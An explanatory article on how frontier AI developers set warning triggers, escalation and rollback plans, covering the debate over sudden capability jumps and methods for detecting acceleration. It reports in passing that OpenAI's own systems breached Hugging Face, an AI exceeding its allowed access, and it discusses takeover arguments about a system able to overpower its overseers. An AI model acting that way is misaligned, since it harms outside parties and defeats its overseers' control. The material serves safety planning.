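# Planning warning triggers, escalation and rollback for gradual and sudden gains in AI capability

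## What are warning triggers, escalation and rollback, and why does speed matter?

Warning triggers, escalation and rollback are parts of a plan for noticing that an AI system is gaining a dangerous ability and acting before the ability causes harm. These plans cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the published rules of twelve companies. The dangers that recur most often in those rules are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

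A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer judges that a model needs stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets one such threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026): the point at which a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. Safeguards take time to build, so a developer that looks only for the threshold itself may find out too late to have them ready. The developer therefore also sets a warning trigger, a measurable sign below the threshold that starts a planned response. Google DeepMind calls its triggers "alert thresholds" in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and may base them on test results, expert judgement and other evidence. The safety margin is the distance between the trigger and the level of ability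 that the developer believes is dangerous.

Escalation means passing a warning to people with more authority, inside or outside the company, within a time limit. OpenAI has a strict version for its most capable models in training. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), likely breaches of critical security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams, which OpenAI expects to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These alarms concern a model's behavior, but warnings about its capabilities can be escalated the same way.

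Rollback means withdrawing a model or a feature, or returning users to an earlier version. It is easiest when the developer keeps the last accepted version, the most recent model that passed its safety review, ready to run. An older version of Anthropic's policy, quoted by METR, required the company to replace a model with one below the capability threshold if it could not apply the stricter safeguards the model needed, or an adequate stopgap.

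### Where developers can test a model, and where they can stop it

A developer first pretrains a frontier model, adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. During pretraining, the developer saves copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, and can test any of them. In the policy that METR quotes, Microsoft commits to a first screening during pretraining, another when it ends and another before release. Nobody uses the model during pretraining, so the developer can stop simply by halting the run and keeping the checkpoint. Testing is harder because a partly trained model follows instructions poorly, and a low score may mean only that the testers failed to bring out an ability the model has. Bringing out an ability with prompts, tools, surrounding software or light further training is called elicitation.

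Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This is part of post-training, after which Google DeepMind checks versions of a model for new capabilities or a material gain in performance. Developers can also stop training at this stage. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards at a smaller scale. Help Net Security attributed the decision to a breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's own systems, and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet OpenAI's highest threshold for cyberattack ability.

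In the next stage, internal deployment, the company's own staff use the model, often before any outsider does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in sandboxes, closed-off computing environments without live internet access. Once employees start using it, they can give it access to more of the internet, the company's messages, its code and its internal infrastructure, according to a Chinese news report on the post, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The developer can end internal use by cutting off its own staff, without disrupting customers. But outsiders may learn of the model late. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model could pose certain risks well beyond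 those it has already analysed in public.

A limited release gives selected outsiders access to the model. Microsoft describes this as a way to learn how a model performs in use before making it widely available. The developer also knows whose access to end if something goes wrong. Google DeepMind may skip its full assessment of critical capabilities for a low-risk deployment, such as a release to a few trusted testers, if the responsible body in the company accepts the remaining risk.

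After general release, users may find capabilities the developer missed. A new prompt or better surrounding software can add to what a model does without changing its weights. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules on dangerous capabilities, allows for this by treating any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The model still runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can block some answers, move users to a weaker model for some subjects, or withdraw the model.

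Publishing the weights ends that control. Anyone can run the model on their own machines, and nobody can recall the copies. Google DeepMind warns that people may also be able to remove any safeguard the developer trained into the model. The developer's last chance to test the model and stop its release is before publication. So when OpenAI plans to release weights, its rules provide for training the model further as part of the tests, as an attacker could.

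Developers must act earlier for more severe capability thresholds. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) defines two levels. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys such a model. "Critical" capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. A warning just before release would therefore be late for a Critical model, though early enough for a High one.

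### Warning time and response time

Some abilities improve a little with each version of a model. Others seem to appear suddenly after a single training run, or with a new tool or way of prompting, though researchers dispute how many of these jumps are real and how many result from how the tests are scored. For planning purposes, whether a gain is gradual or sudden depends as much on how often people test the model and how quickly they can respond as on the model itself. A gradual gain leaves time for several tests and a full response before the ability reaches the danger level. A sudden gain goes from below the warning trigger to the danger level between two tests, or in less time than a response takes.

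Warning time is the time between the first detectable sign of a capability and the point where that capability becomes dangerous. A sign is detectable only when somebody runs a test that can show it. Response time is the time needed to confirm the sign, decide what to do, and put safeguards or a rollback in place. The main requirement is that warning time must be longer than response time.

Suppose a developer tests every three months and needs two months to respond, and an ability takes twelve months to climb from the warning trigger to the danger level. At worst, the ability passes the trigger the day after a test, and the developer detects it at the next test, three months later. That leaves nine months before the danger level, and the response takes two, so the developer has seven to spare.

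Now suppose the climb takes one month. If the ability passes the trigger the day after a test, it reaches the danger level a month later, two months before the next test. The developer completes its response five months after the climb began, by which time the model has been dangerous for four months. If the climb begins at a random time, there is only a one in three chance that a test falls within it. Even a test on the first day of the climb gives only one month of warning, and the response takes two.

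This developer can be sure of acting in time only if a climb lasts more than five months, which is the test interval plus the response time. If the climb lasts less than two months, the developer will always act too late. Between two and five months, the outcome depends on when the test falls. With a four-month climb, for example, the developer acts in time in two cases out of three.

To act in time reliably, the developer would need to shorten both the interval between tests and its response time. With weekly tests alone, it would notice the one-month climb with about three weeks left, but would still need two months to respond. With a one-week response but tests still three months apart, it would act in time in roughly one case out of four. With both weekly tests and a one-week response, it would have about two weeks to spare, and the climb would count as gradual. The same climb would be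 sudden for a rival on the slower schedule, or for a government that learns about new models from quarterly reports.

A schedule that works today can also fail later if AI progress speeds up. If progress doubled in speed, the twelve-month climb would take six months, and the developer in the example would have as little as a month to spare. After a second doubling, the climb would take three months, and the developer would act in time in one case out of three. Anthropic has a threshold meant to capture the onset of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work. The company is concerned that automated AI research could make every other threat on its list develop very quickly. Google DeepMind may test more often or move its alert thresholds if the pace of progress suggests that its safety margin has become too small.

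The idea behind the condition dates back at least to Google DeepMind's first framework. When announcing it, Google DeepMind (2024) undertook to test models often enough to have notice before one reached a critical level. Its current alert thresholds are similarly meant to flag that a model may reach such a level before the next full assessment. Neither the 2024 undertaking nor the current thresholds specify how much notice is enough. Under the 2024 framework, if a warning came before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause further deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests.

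A hold helps because stopping a model can take far less time than building safeguards for it. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's "Control Room" can cut off further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order. That doesn't include the time people need to decide on the order, and stopping quickly is of little use if the next test that could reveal a problem is two months away.

Constant testing has drawbacks. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes that it once finished a round of tests three days past a three-month limit, and that in October 2024 it extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed elicitation. It found that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. This concern is reasonable, since a hurried test that misses an ability gives no warning. The longer interval is safer when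 abilities rise slowly, though, and Anthropic's review at the time did describe capabilities as improving fairly smoothly with scale. Continuous monitoring also requires extra computing, an estimated 20% for the model activity that OpenAI's system covers, according to Help Net Security.

### What the companies' frameworks have in common

The December 2025 edition of METR's comparison identifies nine parts that recur across the twelve frameworks. In outline, a company sets capability thresholds, tests its models against them, tightens security and deployment safeguards as a model comes close, and stops if the safeguards are not ready. All twelve companies describe deployment safeguards, such as filters and monitoring, and make some provision for accountability and for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of the weights against theft. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions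 for halting a deployment, and nine address when or how often to test. Eight state conditions for halting development, and only seven commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing.

METR's list of common parts includes test timing but not response time, so the frameworks cover test timing more fully than response time. Even the test intervals vary a good deal. The South Korean internet company Naver aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, and sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Microsoft repeats its screening at least every six months to catch improvements made after training. If it tested only every six months, a one-month climb would fall entirely between tests five times out of six, so its additional tests during pretraining and before deployment matter.

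Several of the documents have changed since METR compared them. METR's index, *Published company policies*, lists five editions of Anthropic's policy later than the one in the comparison. In that earlier edition, Anthropic tied a pause in training to its own models' capabilities and its own security. In the current one, its firm commitments to delay a highly capable model depend on its competitors. They apply if Anthropic has a significant lead, or if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety and it has not yet matched them. Anthropic argues that when one developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It adds that it may still pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

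OpenAI's rules are also changing. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training After Hugging Face*. METR's count of eight companies with conditions for halting development is from December 2025 and includes both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may be out of date.

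## Do AI capabilities jump, or do they only seem to?

Some apparent jumps in AI ability come from how researchers score a test. Others remain when the scoring changes, although most of the evidence for these comes from small models learning simple skills. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many jumps are real. The answer affects how much warning a developer can expect. Even a jump that comes from the scoring can be dangerous if a model can do harm only by completing the whole task.

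### The dispute of 2022 and 2023

By 2022, developers could predict fairly well how a larger model would do overall. Training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell smoothly as they added data, computing power and parameters (mostly weights, whose number is the usual measure of a model's size). In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out that particular skills were much harder to predict. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%. Every Gopher model below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the largest, with 280 billion, scored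 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compared predicting a particular skill to forecasting a day's weather, which is harder than forecasting a season's average.

A few months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called such skills emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them, larger models have them, and nobody could have predicted them by extending the smaller models' results. On the paper's charts, scores stay near chance until the models reach a certain size, then climb well above chance.

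One of their examples is Word in Context, a test of understanding what a word means in its sentence. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without a major change of design. Some prompting methods also began to work only at large sizes. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step beat ordinary prompting only from about 100 billion parameters. A tester who saw no benefit from this method on a small model might have left it out of later tests on models large enough to benefit.

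Wei and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence for jumps might be misleading, because a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can hide steady improvement. On six of their tasks, models were already assigning more probability to the right answer while their scores were still near chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer.

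*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the scoring rule explains most of the jumps. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gets each token right with probability p, its chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is roughly p^L. When only a perfect answer counts, a small improvement in p can therefore produce a large improvement in the score. If researchers instead count the wrong tokens, the expected number is about L × (1 − p), which falls steadily as p rises.

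Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens would need changing to make them correct, the jump became a smooth rise. When they kept the strict scoring but added more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. Two strict scoring rules also accounted for over 92% of the claimed cases of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. One required an exact match with the expected text, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the right option first. On the multiple-choice tasks, the jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappeared when the score reflected the probability they gave each option.

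"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports producing jumps on purpose, by applying harsh scoring to image models that had never seemed to show jumps before. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, concluded that artificial general intelligence will be foreseeable. That goes further than the experiments support, because they rescored tasks that researchers already knew about, and foreseeing a new ability also requires somebody to think of testing for it.

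### A task with twenty steps

The scoring argument is easiest to see with a task of 20 steps that must all go right, where each step succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of failed steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

From the second row to the last, accuracy on each step rises by nine percentage points, while the chance of finishing the task rises by seventy. A small test makes the contrast look even larger. When accuracy on each step is 0.80, a tester who makes 50 attempts will more likely than not see no successes, and might report that the model can't do the task.

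This explains the shape of the curve but doesn't solve the practical problem. For someone who needs a working weapon or a complete break-in to a computer network, getting 19 steps out of 20 right may be useless. The last column of the table is then the better measure of danger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that for general capabilities, too, people often care about the all-or-nothing measure. It adds that researchers may recognise the smoother measure only after the jump, when they know what to look for.

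When a developer knows the steps in a task, it can use accuracy on each step as a warning trigger. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the failure rate per step halves every six months, from 20% to 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%. The chance of completing the task rises from 1% to 12%, 36%, 60% and 78%. This steep rise takes two years, so a developer that tests every three months would have warning of it. If a single training run cut the failure rate from 10% to 1%, the chance of completing the task would jump between two versions.

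Real steps are rarely independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge about tokens. A model that corrects its own mistakes will do better than the table suggests, but if an early mistake ruins every later step, accuracy on those steps may help little. If someone can try ten times and recognise a success, a 12% chance per attempt also becomes a 73% chance of succeeding at least once. A model can therefore be dangerous despite a low score on a single attempt when failures have little consequence and are easy to spot.

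### Jumps that remain when the scoring changes

Several later experiments used smoother measures and still found sudden changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on MMLU and on C-Eval, another multiple-choice exam. It measured both whether each model answered correctly and how much probability the model gave to the right answer. Both measures stayed flat until the training loss fell below a certain level, then improved. Developers already track the loss, so it could serve as a warning sign, but they can locate the threshold only after some model has passed it.

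Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, proposed an explanation that partly supports both views. Training starts from random numbers set by a "seed". Zhao and colleagues trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that hadn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. But a researcher who trained only one model at each size could still see a sudden jump if the run at one size failed and the run at the next succeeded.

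Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a language model with half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies, replaced the final layers of each with random values, and trained each copy on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most copies failed even to answer in the right format. With 10%, the copies split into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored at about the level of guessing or better. The split at 10% remained when the researchers used a continuous measure. These copies were a substitute for whole models trained from scratch, which would have taken more compute, so the result may not carry over to frontier models. If it does, developers may be able to predict the average over many possible runs, but their own run could differ from that average, and they can rarely afford to repeat their largest runs. A smaller model's failure would also be weak evidence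 that its successor will fail.

Other researchers have looked for jumps within a single training run. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study by Olsson and colleagues of 34 models. Every model with more than one layer abruptly became better at using its context, the text already in front of it, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. At the same point in training, these models developed induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

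Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a set of openly available models with saved checkpoints. They tested five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it gave to the right number stayed very low, then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. The timing of the jump varied from seed to seed, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

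Baherwani and colleagues then looked for the cause in the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on to predict the next one. They copied these patterns from the checkpoint just after a jump into the checkpoint just before it, and most of the missing ability appeared. This is good evidence that something inside the model had changed. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change took less than 1% of training.

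A jump in what a model produces can also follow a slow change inside it. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracked a model of 360 million parameters after every step of further training. For one sentence, the model's internal preference for the target word grew by about 0.01 a step, and its output hardly changed for nine steps. Then the word's probability rose from 0.5 to 0.95 in a single step. For another sentence, the change was gradual at first but became a jump when the researchers made the training steps 50% larger. So the developer's training settings can affect how suddenly an ability appears.

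Training loss may not show these changes. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a tiny model on Shakespeare, one character at a time. The average length of the correct words it wrote rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters in a fairly short stretch of training, while the loss curve stayed smooth. Their evidence is weaker than Baherwani and colleagues' because they count a word as correct only if every letter is right, and this all-or-nothing scoring could make a gradual gain look more sudden.

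An ability can also disappear and return. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) built simple tests that separate copying a familiar pattern from working out a general rule. They found that models switched suddenly between the two throughout pretraining, even when loss and ordinary test scores looked stable. A developer that tests only one checkpoint might test the model while it is copying and conclude that it can't generalise.

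*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all reported jumps. It leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in the mechanism. That seems fair. The experiments show that jumps can happen in small models, but not how often a large model will suddenly acquire a complicated and dangerous skill.

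Part of the remaining disagreement is about the word "emergence". In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) want to reserve it for cases where a system reorganises itself in a way that allows a simpler description, whether or not the change is abrupt. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) thinks the debate over scoring misses what matters, because abilities arise from the combined behaviour of many simple parts and can't be worked out from any one of them. A developer can plan without settling either question, because an ability could be emergent in both senses and still develop slowly enough for a full response.

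### Can anyone forecast a jump?

If a jump depends on some component forming inside the model, detecting that component might give advance notice. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested this with induction heads, which depend on a simpler component that forms first and attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 small models with identical settings but different seeds, and raised an alarm in each when the simpler component reached a set strength. The ability to copy repeated sequences followed a median of 975 steps later, or about 15% of the training run. A rule based on training loss put the runs in order just as well, but gave a median of only 50 steps' notice.

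Howe also predicted when the ability would arrive, to within a window 300 steps wide. The ability arrived within that window in all 15 runs held back for checking. With the rule fixed in advance, the prediction was also correct for all 10 runs of a wider model and for 9 of 10 runs in a different artificial language.

The method failed a test that Howe designed to break it. In a third language, the simpler component was useful on its own, so it formed even when the training data or the model's design made the full ability impossible. The method raised a false alarm in all 10 such runs. Howe removed the false alarms by also requiring an early improvement in the model's behaviour.

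This is a single-author preprint, and its method works only when researchers already know an ability's precursor. For the ability to help with a cyberattack, they would first have to find a precursor, if one exists. The false alarms show that even a known precursor is not enough for a reliable warning, because a component that precedes one ability may also serve other purposes.

### Four sources of suddenness

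The scoring rule is one reason a gain can look sudden. Infrequent testing, better elicitation after training, and contests in which a small lead decides the outcome can have the same effect, and each needs a different remedy.

Gaps between tests matter across model sizes as well as over time. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% between the 13-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions, a thirteenfold increase in size. With no model in between, nobody can tell whether the rise was steep or steady. Schaeffer and colleagues list sparse sampling of large models as one cause of apparent emergence. A developer can fill part of the gap by testing intermediate models and checkpoints, but Baherwani and colleagues' results suggest that a simple skill can still appear between two closely spaced checkpoints.

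Elicitation can produce a gain after training has ended. Ganguli and colleagues warned that people may not know about an ability until somebody gives the model the right input. Their example was AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found ways to make it discuss any subject.

Today a developer or user can also change the harness, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines as the code around a model that controls how it is called. The harness writes prompts, runs tools and tracks progress, so it can make a large difference on long tasks. Suppose a model scores 60% on a test of long tasks with a standard harness and 97% with one designed around the model's strengths.

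The lower figure is fairer for comparing models, because testers can use the same standard harness for all of them. But a safety team needs to know what a determined user could get out of the model, and the higher score is the better guide to that. With a warning trigger at 80%, a team that used only the standard harness would get no alarm. If an outsider then built the better harness after release, the score would rise by 37 points without a new training run to alert anyone.

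The size of the gap will vary by skill, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* raises the possibility that better surrounding software could produce larger jumps than benchmark trends suggest. It also notes that a company decides when to introduce a new elicitation method, so it can test first. The company has no such control over outsiders who build their own harnesses.

In a contest, the outcome can change suddenly even if the AI system improves slowly and everyone measures it well. Suppose defenders need ten days to repair a software flaw, and attackers using an AI system need eleven days to develop a way to exploit it, so they finish a day too late. If the system improves enough to cut the attackers' time to nine days, they have a day to use the exploit before the flaw is repaired. A test of the AI system alone would show only a modest gain.

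A contest with many rounds magnifies a small advantage in the same way as the 20-step task. If one side has a 45% chance of winning each of 101 independent rounds, it has about a 16% chance of winning the majority. If its chance in each round rises to 55%, its chance of winning the majority rises to about 84%. The danger level also depends on the opponent, so it can change even if the model doesn't, for example if defenders become slower at repairing flaws. To get warning of this, a developer has to measure the defenders too.

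### Continuous progress or a critical point?

The dispute over benchmarks grows out of an older argument about whether AI will become powerful gradually or pass a critical point after which everything changes quickly. Small-model experiments can't settle that argument, because one skill can jump while overall progress stays smooth, and the pace of a capability index can change without a jump in any single skill.

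Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for continuous progress in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Many people are trying to build useful AI, so he expects somebody to build a slightly worse version of any powerful system before the powerful one arrives. For example, an AI system that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is excellent at it. These weaker systems would already have large, visible effects on the economy. He calls this a "slow takeoff," though it would still be fast by ordinary standards. He defines it as economic output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

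Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect a critical point. Yudkowsky has often pointed out that chimpanzee and human brains are built on much the same plan, yet only humans went on to build cities and spacecraft. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, so an easy improvement was still available. AI developers are always looking for useful abilities, he argues, so they should leave fewer large gains of this kind undiscovered.

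Yudkowsky also compares AI that improves itself to a nuclear chain reaction, where a slight change in one number can completely change the result. If each reaction sets off an average of 0.99 others, the chain reaction dies away, but at 1.01 it grows to about 21,000 times its original size after 1,000 rounds. The comparison holds only if each improvement in AI makes the next one easier by enough to keep the process going. If hardware or the time needed for experiments limits AI research, growth might be much slower.

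Soares described a related worry, which he calls the "sharp left turn", in a 2022 essay. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will extend well beyond what it was trained on, but its good behaviour will not. Tests of weaker systems would then be a poor guide to the stronger one, however many a developer ran.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares put the critical point at the moment when an AI system could defeat humanity if it tried. Engineers can test their safety methods only on systems that lack this power, but the methods must work the first time on a system that has it. A smooth rise in capability would still reach that point. The philosopher William MacAskill, reviewing the book in 2025, objected that the argument relies too heavily on a large and sudden gap between the systems people can study and the one they must get right. If progress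 is more gradual, he argues, people can learn from systems only a little weaker than the dangerous one and use them to help with safety research.

A developer setting warning triggers therefore needs to know how much they can learn about the next model from a weaker one. If Christiano and MacAskill are right, early versions of a dangerous ability will appear in time to be measured, though the full ability may follow soon after. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a developer could see every measurable ability rise smoothly, respond to every warning on time, and still be unprepared for the first system able to overpower the people in charge of it.

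## How can a gradual rise or an acceleration be detected?

A developer can miss a slow gain because it usually compares each new model with the one before. Suppose a developer runs a full safety assessment whenever a model scores at least 5 points above its predecessor on some test. If every version gains 2 points, ten versions gain 20 points in total without triggering an assessment. Comparing each version with the last one the developer fully assessed solves this. The third version would then be 6 points above that baseline, and the developer would have to assess it.

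The increase that crosses a threshold may also be too small to attract attention. On one long virology task, Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 a sign of notable ability. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79, and the later Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.81.

An acceleration is harder to detect than a rise because the developer has to notice a change in the speed of improvement. This requires several readings and a measure that keeps working as models improve.

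### When a test reaches its ceiling

Tests stop registering gains once models answer nearly every question correctly. In a common statistical model of testing, a gain in ability that raises a score from 50% to 73% would raise a score of 95% only to 98%. On a 50-question test, that is one or two more correct answers, which could easily be luck.

METR's time horizons show how a measure of capability can become unreliable as models improve. A time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR fits a curve of success rate against task length and finds where it crosses 50%. It also publishes an 80% horizon from the same curve, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned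 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that limit. If one model had a 20-hour horizon and its successor an 80-hour horizon, those tasks could not reliably distinguish them.

Anthropic had the same trouble with a set of automated research tasks. It had used them to rule out danger, reasoning that a model that failed them could not be close to automating AI research. Mythos Preview did so well that Anthropic no longer treats the set as evidence that a model falls short. In one task, which involved speeding up a piece of code, Mythos Preview made the code run 399 times faster, while Anthropic equated a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of human work.

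On the same task, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with a standard harness and 427-fold with an experimental one, so a developer following a trend has to use the same harness throughout.

A capability index combines many tests, so it can keep tracking progress after models reach the top score on any one of them. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places models and tests on one scale. A model should score about 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its ability. When a test becomes too easy, harder tests that overlap with it extend the scale. Anthropic keeps its own version, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. An index still needs tests that are hard enough for the newest models. Most of the tests in Anthropic's index were below Mythos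 Preview's level, so the company was much less sure of that model's score.

### The cumulative sum

With an index in place, the developer needs a rule for deciding when the pace has changed. One simple rule, long used in factory quality control, is the cumulative sum. The developer keeps a running total S and updates it after each reading:

S becomes max(0, S + x − k)

Here x is the gain since the last reading and k is an allowance for normal progress. If the result is negative, S goes back to zero. The developer raises an alarm when S passes a fixed level, h. Small excesses that would be insignificant on their own add up, while an ordinary month lowers S.

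Suppose an index normally gains 1.25 points a month, or 15 a year. The developer wants to detect a doubling to 2.5 points a month, so it sets k halfway between the two rates, at 1.875, and sets h at 4. At the doubled rate, S grows by 2.5 − 1.875 = 0.625 a month and reaches 4 after about 6.4 months.

| Pace | Gain per month | Growth of S per month | Time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.25 | none | never |
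| 1.4 times normal | 1.75 | none | never |
| 1.9 times normal | 2.375 | 0.5 | about 8 months |
| 2 times normal | 2.5 | 0.625 | about 6.4 months |
| 3 times normal | 3.75 | 1.875 | about 2.1 months |

The same rule detects a jump. If the index rises by 6.1 points in a single month, S goes from zero to 4.225 and the alarm sounds at once. A rule applied to each month separately, with an alarm at 6 points, would also detect that jump but would never detect a rise of 2.5 points a month.

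These numbers are illustrative and leave out noise. Real index scores vary with the choice of tests and with chance. Suppose random error gives each month's gain a standard deviation of 2 points, independently of other months. By a standard approximation, the rule would then raise a false alarm about every two years at the normal pace and take about six months on average to detect a doubling. Raising h to 8 would reduce false alarms to about one every nine years, but detection would take nearly a year. During that extra delay, progress at the doubled pace would be about as much as in a normal year.

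The right value of h depends on what the alarm triggers. If it triggers a week of extra testing, a false alarm every two years does little harm. If it halts a training run, the developer will want more certainty. The developer can set two alarms, with a low h for the extra tests and a higher h for the halt.

The rule also misses a slow acceleration if the developer recalculates its "normal" pace after every release, because the acceleration becomes part of the baseline. Infrequent readings delay the alarm. With releases four months apart and no readings in between, a doubled pace would raise the alarm only at the second release, after eight months. The rule also doesn't detect steady progress, which can bring a model to a dangerous level without any change of pace, so the developer needs an ordinary warning trigger based on the level of the index as well.

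### A bend at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes its tests of the model, reported a change of slope. Anthropic took the models that had each set a new high on its capability index, then fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. The second slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the first, depending on which model marked the break.

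The range is wide because the later line is fitted to so little data that one strong model can make it very steep. The pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Claude Opus 4.6, which was released only two months before Mythos Preview. When Anthropic repeated the calculation without some of the tests and models, the size of the bend varied a good deal. Anthropic also refitted the index at each past release, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. A developer tuning a cumulative sum could use the same check to estimate how many false alarms the method would have produced.

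At the time, Anthropic did not know whether the faster pace would last. Its next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about one point above the old trend line, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview, which looks more like a single step than a lasting acceleration. But Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, so it was poor evidence of how fast Anthropic's best models were improving.

### Anthropic's twofold yardstick

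Anthropic tracks the rate of AI progress because one of its capability thresholds concerns that rate. A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. Doubling the pace means making roughly two years of progress in one year, so a brief burst would not count.

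The speed-up also has to come from AI, because Anthropic wants to detect the early stages of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Hiring more people or buying more computers can raise the pace of progress without that loop. Doubling each researcher's output does not double the pace, because further gains get harder to find and promising ideas still need computing power for large experiments.

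Anthropic therefore uses the overall pace of progress to rule out that the threshold has been reached. If progress has not sped up at all, the company can be reasonably sure that AI has not sped it up. This inference could fail if something else were slowing progress, such as ideas becoming harder to find. AI could then be doing a great deal of the work while the index rose at its usual rate.

In April the index had sped up, so Anthropic had to explain why it thought Mythos Preview was still below the threshold. It interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and concluded that AI had given them little help. It also pointed out that the slope reflected the work of earlier models, so it could not be used to measure what Mythos Preview itself would contribute. Staff reported being about four times as productive with the model as with no AI, but Anthropic estimated that doubling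 the pace this way would take a boost roughly ten times larger. Anthropic also followed up early claims that the model had made major research contributions, and found that the contributions were smaller than they had first seemed, or different.

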